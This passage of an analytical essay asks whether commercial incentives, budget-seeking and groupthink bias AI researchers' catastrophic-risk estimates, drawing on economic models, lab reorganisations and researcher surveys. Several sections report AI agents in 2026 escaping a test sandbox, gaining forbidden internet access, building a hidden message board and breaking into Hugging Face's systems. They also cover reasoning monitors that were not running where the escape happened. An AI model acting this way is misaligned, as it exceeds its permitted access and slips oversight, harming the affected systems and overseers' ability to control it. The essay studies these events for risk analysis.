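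The comparison changes once she counts other people. With about 8 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk is 80 million expected deaths. Her net loss of $2.6 million comes to about three cents per death, and hardly anyone could knowingly choose the shares over those lives. But if she doubts that the slowdown would reduce the risk at all, she doesn't have to face that choice. A financial stake could therefore change her belief without her feeling greedy.

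Her opinion alone wouldn't bring about a slowdown either. If changing her mind raised the chance of a slowdown by one in 100,000, her expected loss on the shares would be $27 and her expected gain in personal safety would be worth about $1. Both amounts are trivial compared with the discomfort of believing every day that her project endangers her family.

However, one in 100,000 of 80 million lives is still 800 lives. Being wrong matters little only if she ignores the harm to others, so a researcher who cares about strangers has a strong reason to get the answer right. She may not feel how much 800 lives matter. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a draft on why AI researchers may underrate the danger, lists scope insensitivity, the tendency to react similarly to harms of very different sizes. That bias would also affect researchers who own no shares.

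### When denial spreads between colleagues

So far the researcher has been deceiving herself alone. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models what happens when people work on a project together and all see the same news about whether it is a good venture or a bad one. Each person decides whether to accept the news, and then whether to keep working. What each of them eventually receives is

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × colleagues' average effort]

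Here θ is the project's value, which is θH after good news and a lower θL after bad news. A share α of a person's fate depends on their own effort, and the remaining 1 − α depends on everyone else's. Nobody in the model has private information, so people can't be copying colleagues who might know better.

The result depends on whether θL, the value of carrying on after bad news, is positive or negative. If it is positive, colleagues who ignore the news and carry on make the outcome less bad, so the truth is easier to accept. If it is negative, their denial makes the outcome worse, so the truth is more painful and each person has more reason to deny it too. Denial therefore spreads when it is harmful, which Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion".

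He derives a condition for this effect to be strong enough to trap a whole group, where q is the probability of good news:

(1 − q) × (θH − θL) < (1 − α) × (−θL)

The left side is the ordinary appeal of believing in the good venture rather than the bad one, weighted by how likely bad news was. The right side is the harm a person suffers in the bad case because colleagues carry on regardless. When the right side is larger and people are moderately sensitive to hope and dread, the group can settle into either of two stable patterns, one where everyone faces the facts and one where everyone denies them.

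For example, suppose θH is 10, θL is −5 and α is 0.1. If the chance of bad news is 10%, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 4.5, so collective denial can sustain itself. The condition fails in this example once the chance of bad news reaches 30%. A group can most easily ignore a disaster together when it seems unlikely.

Frontier labs resemble the ventures that Bénabou considers most prone to collective delusion. Such ventures involve new and complex technology, usually bring profits but carry a small chance of disaster, and leave their participants few ways out. A researcher can resign and eventually sell her shares, but she would still be exposed to the risk of human extinction.

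The model doesn't by itself explain why capabilities researchers would be in deeper denial than safety staff or the general public, who share the same fate. It also allows for a lab where everyone is realistic. Anthropic, where Hubinger circulated his memo, looks closer to that pattern than to one of enforced silence.

In Bénabou's model, realism or denial tends to spread down a hierarchy, because managers' decisions affect their staff much more than the reverse. A capabilities researcher whose chief executive talks of a 25% chance of disaster would then be less likely to dismiss the danger than one whose chief executive laughs at it. Views of the risk might therefore differ more between employers than between roles.

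### Why their estimates might be too high, or simply better informed

People like to think that they are talented and that their work matters, so short timelines and high risk estimates can both be flattering to AI researchers. A researcher who expects her models to transform the world within five years, or destroy it, can see herself as taking part in one of the most important projects in history rather than making an ordinary software product. The theory of motivated belief could therefore explain a high risk estimate as easily as a low one, which makes the theory hard to refute unless someone says in advance which motive should be stronger.

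A researcher can also believe that the risk is high and still feel comfortable about her job. A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* says that staff at AI companies often expect their own company's survival to lower the risk, since a leading lab can push for good policies and demonstrate cheap safety measures. If motivated belief works this way, it would distort the researcher's view of whether her own work helps but not her p(doom), so a survey that asked only for p(doom) would miss it.

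The post argues that a company could accept a risk of extinction that nearly all its employees would reject. This could happen if, for example, the company hires people whose beliefs are already biased, which would be selection rather than distortion.

Worried researchers may also keep working because they see no point in stopping alone. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which researchers would stop capabilities work for some months, but only if enough of their peers at other labs promised the same. It lists what they would risk, including their jobs and, for many foreign staff in the United States, their right to stay. Someone on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. It also warns that the public may take researchers' continued work as a sign that the danger is modest. That inference is wrong if they stay because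 they feel powerless, and it is also wrong in that case to assume they must be in denial.

Capabilities researchers may instead give low estimates because they know more. They watch training runs fail and see models make foolish mistakes that never appear in product demonstrations. A low estimate based on such evidence wouldn't be distorted.

The sociologist MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, rejects the idea that the people nearest to a technology trust it most and the ignorant fear it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London survey, cite him for the claim that those closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed. They think their results support this. But they compared researchers with the public, and universities with companies, and did not directly compare people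 who build frontier models with people who only work near them.

More uncertainty doesn't imply a lower estimate of risk. An engineer who is unsure what the next model will do has less reason than a confident salesperson to put the risk at 0.1%, and less reason than a confident critic to put it at 90%. If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, capabilities researchers will probably avoid both extremes.

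People who build a model aren't always the best judges of it, either. Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with, and found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings. Capabilities researchers may likewise miss flaws in their own models.

### What the view predicts

If commercial pressure leads capabilities researchers to understate the risk, they should give lower estimates than equally informed outsiders. The closest comparison group is academics who train language models, though few of them have seen a lab's unpublished results. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI. Commercial pressure could explain this, but so could selection, if people who worry less about AI are more likely to work at companies.

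The bias should be smaller where mistakes have consequences for the researcher. A researcher who wrongly expects a training run to succeed will soon find out, and may have to explain the wasted computing time. Her forecasts of next month's results should therefore be less biased than her estimate of extinction risk.

Risk estimates should also fall as a researcher's equity grows. Comparing colleagues who joined a few months apart, on either side of a jump in the company's valuation, would test this better than following people over time. The colleagues do similar work and see the same evidence, but the earlier hire holds shares worth several times as much. Following people over time is less informative because a lab's shares tend to rise when its models improve, and better models may give staff new reasons to worry.

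Anthropic's next sale date offers another test of Bénabou and Tirole's argument. The argument concerns stakes that people can't easily sell, so if it's right, researchers who sell much of their stock after the 2026 earnings should become more worried about AI risk than colleagues who keep theirs. The sellers may have been more worried to begin with, so somebody would need to record both groups' risk estimates before the sale.

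If working at a lab leads capabilities researchers to understate the risk, their estimates should rise after they leave. Some have resigned with public warnings, but those who quit out of worry were already worried while they worked there. Researchers who leave for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's new job in another city, would make a fairer sample, though many will still own shares, which could keep their estimates down for a while. The timing of any rise would help show whether the job had changed what they believed or only what they said. If it had changed their beliefs, their estimates should rise gradually over months, as they spend less time with their old colleagues. A jump in the first week would suggest that they had thought the risk was higher all along and hadn't said so.

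## The case that safety teams overstate the risk, and the case that they understate it

A lab's safety team gains money and influence when its colleagues take the danger of AI seriously, so it has a reason to overstate that danger. It also has a reason to understate it, because the team tests the products that fund its salaries, and its employer would like to hear that they are safe. Whether readers should adjust a safety researcher's risk estimate down or up depends on which pressure is stronger.

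### The safety team as a budget-seeking bureau

In 1968 the economist William Niskanen proposed that heads of government departments seek the largest budget they can get, because a bigger budget brings them more pay, prestige and power. In his model, the legislature knows how much it values a department's work, but only the department knows what the work costs. The department can therefore make an all-or-nothing offer, which the legislature will accept as long as the work seems worth the price. A department is the best size when one more unit of work is worth what it costs. In Niskanen's model it grows well past that point, until the waste on the extra work cancels out the benefit of the rest.

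Imagine a safety team that can run n research projects, with these values and costs in millions of dollars:

value to the company = 10n − 0.1n²

cost = 6n

Each project costs $6 million and adds less value than the one before. The 20th adds about $6.1 million and the 21st about $5.9 million, so the company does best with 20 projects, which are worth $160 million and cost $120 million. A team that could make the company choose between its full request and nothing would ask for 40 projects, which are worth $240 million and cost $240 million.

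A lab's executives are harder to mislead about costs than a legislature is, because they approve the salaries and buy the chips. It is easier to mislead them about the value of safety work, which depends on how dangerous AI is, because the safety team is one of their main sources on that danger. Suppose the team believes the risk is 10% but tells them 15%, and they value safety work in proportion to the risk. Each project then looks 50% more valuable, so even executives who know the exact costs will fund 30 projects instead of 20. The extra ten cost $60 million but are worth only $50 million at the team's actual estimate of the risk.

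Executives may expect this exaggeration. If they assume that the team inflates every figure by half, they will treat an honest 10% as less than 7%, and even a scrupulous team will have to exaggerate to be understood correctly. The team also can't exaggerate without limit, because if it persuaded everyone that alignment was hopeless, there would be no point in funding it. A serious but fixable danger best supports a research budget, so a budget-seeking team also has an incentive to exaggerate how much its own work helps, which would lower its stated p(doom).

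The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy disagreed with Niskanen's model, arguing that senior officials often prefer a small, elite unit with interesting work to a large one with many staff and problems. His description seems to fit an alignment researcher better, since she may care more about getting chips for her experiments than about managing 50 people. She would still gain from alarm, but mostly from alarm about the problems she likes to study. Junior staff gain even less from a bigger team, since their salaries don't rise with each new colleague.

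Critics who think AI companies profit from fear have mostly accused the companies' leaders. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts them with tobacco executives, who answered damaging evidence by asking for more research. He writes that the AI industry instead "floods the zone with potential future risks". He argues that this distracted politicians from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. He notes that a 2021 European Commission document on AI risks didn't mention societal collapse, but by September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the industry's language about extinction. The timing suggests that the warnings had an influence, but it isn't evidence of why executives made them.

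Kayser-Bril's argument concerns executives who want weaker regulation, so it doesn't directly apply to safety staff. Commentators who called Hubinger's high estimate "fear marketing" were also suggesting that it helped Anthropic. A critic making the budget argument against safety researchers would need to show that alarm brings their teams more people and computing power.

### Why safety staff might call a release safe

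Safety staff test a new model before the company releases it. If they hold up the launch because they judge the risk unacceptable, the company loses revenue, engineers miss a deadline and a rival may get ahead. The safety team then has to keep working with the people it delayed, and it usually can't prove that it prevented any harm.

Even a small distortion can change a release decision. Suppose company policy blocks a release when the estimated chance of serious harm exceeds 2%, and the evidence supports any estimate from 1% to 4%. A team that would otherwise have settled on 2.2% can allow the release by reporting 1.9%. Outsiders would find it very hard to detect a change of 0.3 percentage points, and the team might not notice it either.

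Short deadlines can also make an honest report too reassuring, because a team with less time is more likely to miss a dangerous flaw and truthfully report that it found nothing. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of its GPT-4o model before the 2024 launch, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024). If a dangerous flaw turned up on average once in 30 days of testing, a nine-day test would miss it about 74% of the time, and a 90-day test about 5% of the time.

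Safety staff may also trust their own methods too much and be slow to see the flaws, like the climate modellers Lahsen studied. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the models. The models escaped by combining previously unknown software flaws.

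OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But it had concentrated them on the work it considered most dangerous, mainly frontier training runs and the use of models inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The monitors weren't running on the tests from which the models escaped. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The company had a method that could probably have caught the problem but misjudged where it was needed, which is a clear case of underestimating the risk from present models. Commercial pressure needn't have caused the mistake, and security and research staff may share the responsibility.

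### How one team could do both

A safety team could overstate the risk from future systems while understating the risk from present ones. The budget motive applies mainly to future systems, because next year's funding depends on dangers that haven't arrived, and nobody can yet check the estimate. Pressure to approve a launch applies to the present model. For example, a researcher who puts the risk at 2% for the model about to go on sale and 15% for later systems might say 1% to help the launch go ahead and 20% to protect her team's budget.

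Hubinger and Leike describe current models as far less worrying than future ones. This isn't evidence of distortion by itself, because an honest researcher would say the same if AI gets harder to oversee as it gets smarter. A better test is to compare what a safety team says about future models with what it says once those models exist. If a team said in 2024 that a model with certain abilities would be dangerous, and then reports a low risk when the company is about to sell such a model, it should be able to explain what it has learned since.

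OpenAI faced a test like this in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and on August 7 OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached it. The company announced this publicly, tightened its monitoring and kept many Astra workloads on hold until they met a stricter security standard. A safety organisation that always gave way to commercial pressure would have found a reason to rate Astra below the Critical level, but the Hugging Face breach had just made the danger hard to deny.

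OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If the new version raises the thresholds as models reach them, it would support the argument that safety teams understate the risk. OpenAI says it wants broader safeguards that cover training as well as release.

### The Superalignment team's computing power

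In July 2023 OpenAI warned that superintelligence might kill or enslave people, and announced a team called Superalignment to find a way to control it. The company promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on this work over four years. If warning about risk brings safety teams more resources, this team should have been well resourced.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team. They said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. The team still published research on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another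 said the team had been short of chips from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

One source said OpenAI never told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% in each of the four years, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the last. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That is less than half of the 5% an even split would have provided, but it would match the early years of a plan to deliver most of the computing power at the end.

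OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before the later years arrived. Its leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had just resigned, and the company reassigned the remaining 25 or so members. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that year, OpenAI said it was still honouring the 20% commitment, which Altman described as covering safety work across the company.

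This history doesn't fit the budget-seeking model well. OpenAI's leaders had publicly accepted the alarming premise before the team did any work, yet they still gave most of the chips to other projects. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing at OpenAI to win the argument over computing power. If they were right, a powerful ally was more useful to the team than a frightening estimate. Still, alarm did bring the team about 25 staff and a public promise, and researchers elsewhere may have hoped it would bring them more.

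Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They wanted to emphasize testing models under development over theorizing about how to control far more powerful ones. A researcher who took this advice would have had more to gain from finding a flaw in the next product than from raising her estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

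### Later reorganisations and the size of safety teams

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a person at most tasks, fell from about 30 to 16 during that year. He described the departures to Fortune (2024) as "people sort of individually giving up". In October OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team and moved its staff to other groups.

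Departures on this scale can change a team's average estimate even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the 14 people who left had put the risk at 40% on average, and the 16 who stayed had put it at 15%. The team's average would have fallen from about 27% to 15%. The whole change would be due to who left, but a reader might think that commercial pressure had softened the team's views.

OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment group in September 2024 and dissolved it in February 2026. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that the company confirmed it had given the members other roles. The group had seven members, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026). OpenAI has other alignment researchers, so we can infer little from this about their total number.

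In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. This could add to the pressure to approve releases, because the executive in charge of safety also answers for research progress. But safety staff who work closely with the people building a model may learn about problems sooner and have a better chance of getting them fixed. After the 2024 merger, Holmes suggested in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the change might help, but accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

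The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had, at the end of July, disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and says the team still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that both sides agree separate leaders now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI has lost the group best placed to make one overall judgement of those risks, and the kind of department that could lobby for its own budget in the way Niskanen described.

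Recent headcounts for safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are hard to find. The best available measure for Anthropic is the company's own estimate that safety work uses about 6% of its research computing. This isn't directly comparable with the Superalignment team's reported 1–2%, because it counts safety work across the whole company and is a share of research computing only. Companies also decide for themselves what counts as safety, and some of that work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, also improves the product.

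### What changed after the incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI put more resources into safety after the Hugging Face breach. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. When it rebuilt its research systems to a higher security standard, it moved safety and alignment work onto them first. Axios reports that OpenAI also increased the computing power for studying how its models reason. OpenAI told reporters that these changes weren't simply a reaction to the breach, and the discovery about Astra came during the same weeks.

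OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running a model rather than updating it) that it monitors. This 20% is a share of the monitored work alone, so it is very different from the 20% OpenAI promised the Superalignment team. If the monitored work used a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring would take another 5%.

Most of the spending OpenAI described went to containing and monitoring existing models. The company said it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research but didn't give a budget for it or say how many staff it had moved. So there is good evidence that resources for the safety of present models grew, but much less evidence that they grew for research on systems smarter than their overseers.

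According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Anthropic saw no need to pause training, although its models had also broken into outside systems during tests. A documented incident therefore doesn't guarantee a large response. The response may depend on how severe the incident was or how well the company thinks its existing safeguards work.

OpenAI's record suggests that safety teams gain more resources after a visible failure than by giving a high p(doom). This weakens their budget motive to exaggerate the risk from future systems. It also gives them a reason to publicise problems with current models, which would partly offset the pressure to approve a launch.

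### Pressure to hold back findings

The best-documented case of alleged pressure on internal researchers concerns economic research rather than research on catastrophic risk. In December 2025, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, Wired cited four people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One of the two, Tom Cunningham, had left in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reported that his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". He now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models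 and reviews the labs' own risk assessments.

OpenAI disputes this account. It said it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's research to cover how people use AI, its benefits and its effects on society. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* describes a memo that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote after Cunningham left. Kwon argued that the company should build solutions to AI's problems as well as identify them. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it could delay bad news if researchers have to find a solution before they can publish a problem.

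If the anonymous sources are right, the pressure changed what researchers reported. Cunningham evidently didn't come to believe that AI was harmless to workers, and he left because he found it hard to publish high-quality research. Economic research may be unusually sensitive, since a forecast of mass job losses could immediately anger voters and legislators. But Kokotajlo made a similar complaint about catastrophic risk research in 2024, describing a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish on the dangers of AGI.

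OpenAI's exit agreements gave staff another reason to keep quiet. Until 2024, departing employees stood to lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was fixing it. The threat could have deterred criticism even without being enforced, and some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their shares. Although the rule applied to every employee, those who knew the most about safety problems would have had the most information to withhold.

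Fear of dismissal may have a similar effect. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive after she opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The dispute was not about extinction, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is true. Most of her former colleagues probably can't either, but those who believe her may hesitate to oppose a launch.

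Warnings can also fail to reach the people who need them even when no one suppresses them. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had built a new one, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

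## What surveys show about differences by role and employer

Surveys have found that people who work on AI safety are far more worried about catastrophe than other AI researchers. Researchers at companies and at universities appear to differ much less. Hardly anyone has compared capabilities researchers with safety staff at the same lab, though that comparison would be the best evidence of whether their jobs distort their estimates of the risk.

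### Recent polls of researchers and lab staff

More than half of the AI researchers surveyed in autumn 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). That is an opinion about policy, and people with very different risk estimates can share it. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% may want a slowdown because she thinks even that is far too high, while another at 20% may oppose one because she expects a less careful country to take the lead. The figure also combines lab employees with academics, so we can't tell from it whether lab employees were keener on slowing down.

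Anthropic polled its staff over four days in August 2026, and 1,334 employees answered, about a quarter of the staff it had when it went public in November. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared their answers with those of US adults. It found that 91% of the employees who answered and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

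A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), lists the poll's five topics: what AI can do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs. The poll didn't measure p(doom). The study's key findings combine responses from every department, so they don't show whether pretraining engineers and alignment researchers disagree.

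Expectations about progress still matter, because they feed into any ten-year p(doom). Commercial pressure could make someone think superintelligence is more likely to arrive soon and less likely to be dangerous. A shareholder has reason to hope that the models will soon be very powerful and that they will be safe. Suppose that without her job an engineer would see a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years and a 15% chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Her p(doom) would be 9%. If her job changes those figures to 80% and 10%, her p(doom) becomes 8%. A survey that asked only for the final number would show almost no distortion, although both of her beliefs had changed a lot.

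The study attributes the gap between 91% and 39% mainly to Anthropic staff having seen AI save them more time. Staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can do today, but 59% of staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. But people who expected rapid progress were also more likely to apply to Anthropic. The gap therefore doesn't show that working there inflates people's expectations.

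Differences in method explain only a little of the 52-point gap. Depending on the question, 12–21% of the public answered "don't know", and the analysis excluded them. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Counting the public's "don't knows" as people who don't expect a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the pollsters asked a new sample of adults in September, it was 44%, still far below the staff figure.

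Interviews can show in more detail than surveys how lab researchers think about danger. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes conversations with 25 researchers about AI that improves itself. Field writes that researchers at the top AI companies worry most about automating their own jobs. This suggests that capabilities researchers do think about where their work leads. However, the interviewers chose people partly for the variety of their views, so the share who were worried can't be used to estimate the share across the industry.

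### Safety researchers compared with other experts

The most direct comparison by role comes from an earlier survey, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied, a response rate of 10%. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for six of them:

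| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
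| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, while the other two groups leaned slightly towards agreeing. The groups were much closer on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, which is one of the main technical reasons for expecting a catastrophe. So safety researchers and other experts seem to disagree more about whether people could stop AI systems than about how those systems will behave.

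Very few safety researchers took part, probably only seven, since each of their average scores is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7). By the same reasoning, the industry averages fit a group of 14. Even so, the 1.7-point difference between safety researchers and academics on the first statement is about three and a half times its standard error, so it's very unlikely to be due to chance.

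Selection could explain most of this difference. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, ERA:AI, where Field was also a fellow. People who apply to an AI safety fellowship are usually worried about AI before they arrive. Spending months among others who share the worry may have increased it, but that effect wouldn't come from a frontier lab's commercial interests. A similar gap between a lab's safety team and its capabilities researchers therefore wouldn't by itself be evidence of commercial distortion.

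Field also measured how well respondents knew the arguments. He asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. He found that 63% of all respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

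Some capabilities researchers may therefore give low risk estimates because they have never encountered the main argument for danger, rather than because they are deceiving themselves. But the theory of motivated belief also predicts that people will avoid sources likely to bring bad news, so the researchers' incentives could explain why they haven't encountered it. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about AI safety. Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning engineering, so they may have been missing relevant evidence too.

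An older survey covered only people who already worked on AI risk. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, sent two questions to about 117 people at organisations including OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%. Bensinger separated technical safety researchers from people working on governance or strategy but had no category for capabilities researchers, so his results can't show whether the OpenAI staff who replied were more worried than the colleagues building the company's models.

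### Company researchers compared with academics

If money makes researchers play down the danger, people in industry should be less worried than academics. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, by 0.3 points. But the industry group had only 14 people, so chance alone would produce about that large a gap between two groups with identical views. Industry respondents were also the least likely to say that safety work wastes time, though that difference is small too.

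The University College London survey had 4,260 usable responses, so it can detect a difference much more easily. O'Donovan and colleagues invited people who had written AI papers to take part between June 20 and July 22, 2024, and published their analysis in March 2026. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23% in industry or the public sector. The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered.

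The team expected employers' incentives to affect these answers, so it compared the shares of people in universities, firms and the public sector who mentioned a given worry, such as job losses. It counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. With groups of this size, the method could detect a difference of about 1.3 percentage points in a worry that 3% of people mention. However, the researchers sorted the answers into 51 categories, and testing all of them this way would typically produce two or three significant differences by chance alone.

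Company researchers were more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much, which is the clearest sign in this survey that commercial pressure leads researchers to play down risk. But a researcher could believe that AI poses a serious risk and still think the public worries about the wrong things.

The survey also covered whether AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text and images, a question in which they have an obvious financial interest. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of people working in the AI industry supported this, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics' views were close to the public's. The difference is in the direction you'd expect from commercial pressure, but it's only five points, and three quarters of the industry respondents didn't support the option that would save their employers the most money.

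"Industry" is also a much broader category than the frontier labs. It includes people who use AI at a bank or a drug company, whose pay wouldn't change much if Anthropic or OpenAI had to slow down. If working at a frontier lab lowered people's stated risk estimates by 5 percentage points, and one in ten industry respondents worked at one, the industry average would fall by only half a point. A small gap between industry and universities is therefore weak evidence against a large effect inside the labs.

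### How the question changes the answer

Only 3% of answers to the UCL survey's open question named existential risk. A separate 4% were about alignment and keeping control of AI, and some of these may have come from people with the same disasters in mind. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who worked on the survey, contrasts the 3% figure with the many headlines about AI "doomers". O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology.

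The result appears to conflict with an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the organisation AI Impacts. One of its questions was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

Both results can be right, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which she considers nearly certain and can already see doing damage. Respondents answer the open question with the danger that comes to mind first, while those answering the AI Impacts question are asked for a number even if they have rarely thought about it. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for such forecasts treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

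The gap between the median and the mean in the AI Impacts survey also affects how we should compare groups. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, their median is 5% and their mean is 14%. Two teams at a lab could have the same median but very different means if one includes a few people who expect disaster. If a report describes the safety team as "three times as worried", those few people's answers might account for the difference.

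Estimates are naturally higher when a survey covers smaller catastrophes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% if companies and governments take no further precautions. The study counted anything that killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe. That threshold is far below extinction, so the figure isn't comparable with Hubinger's or Amodei's.

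The study also shows why data on roles is hard to get. Some of the experts may have worked for organisations with a commercial interest in AI, and the researchers limited the influence of such interests by collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate. This protects lab employees whose answers their employers wouldn't like, but it also prevents readers from seeing whether lab employees answered differently from everyone else.

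Questions that weigh benefits against risks are even less useful for measuring distortion, because someone can be very enthusiastic about AI and still think it very dangerous. In one survey of AI scientists that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey. Pew Research Center (2025) also found American AI experts far more positive than the public. A stake in AI could make people exaggerate its benefits without changing their view of the risk.

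### Who chooses to answer

Most people who receive these surveys ignore them. The UCL team reports a 7.6% response rate, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses it analysed came from 4.3% of the 99,516 people it invited. A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer resemble those who don't, but interest in a subject is one of the main reasons people fill in a survey about it.

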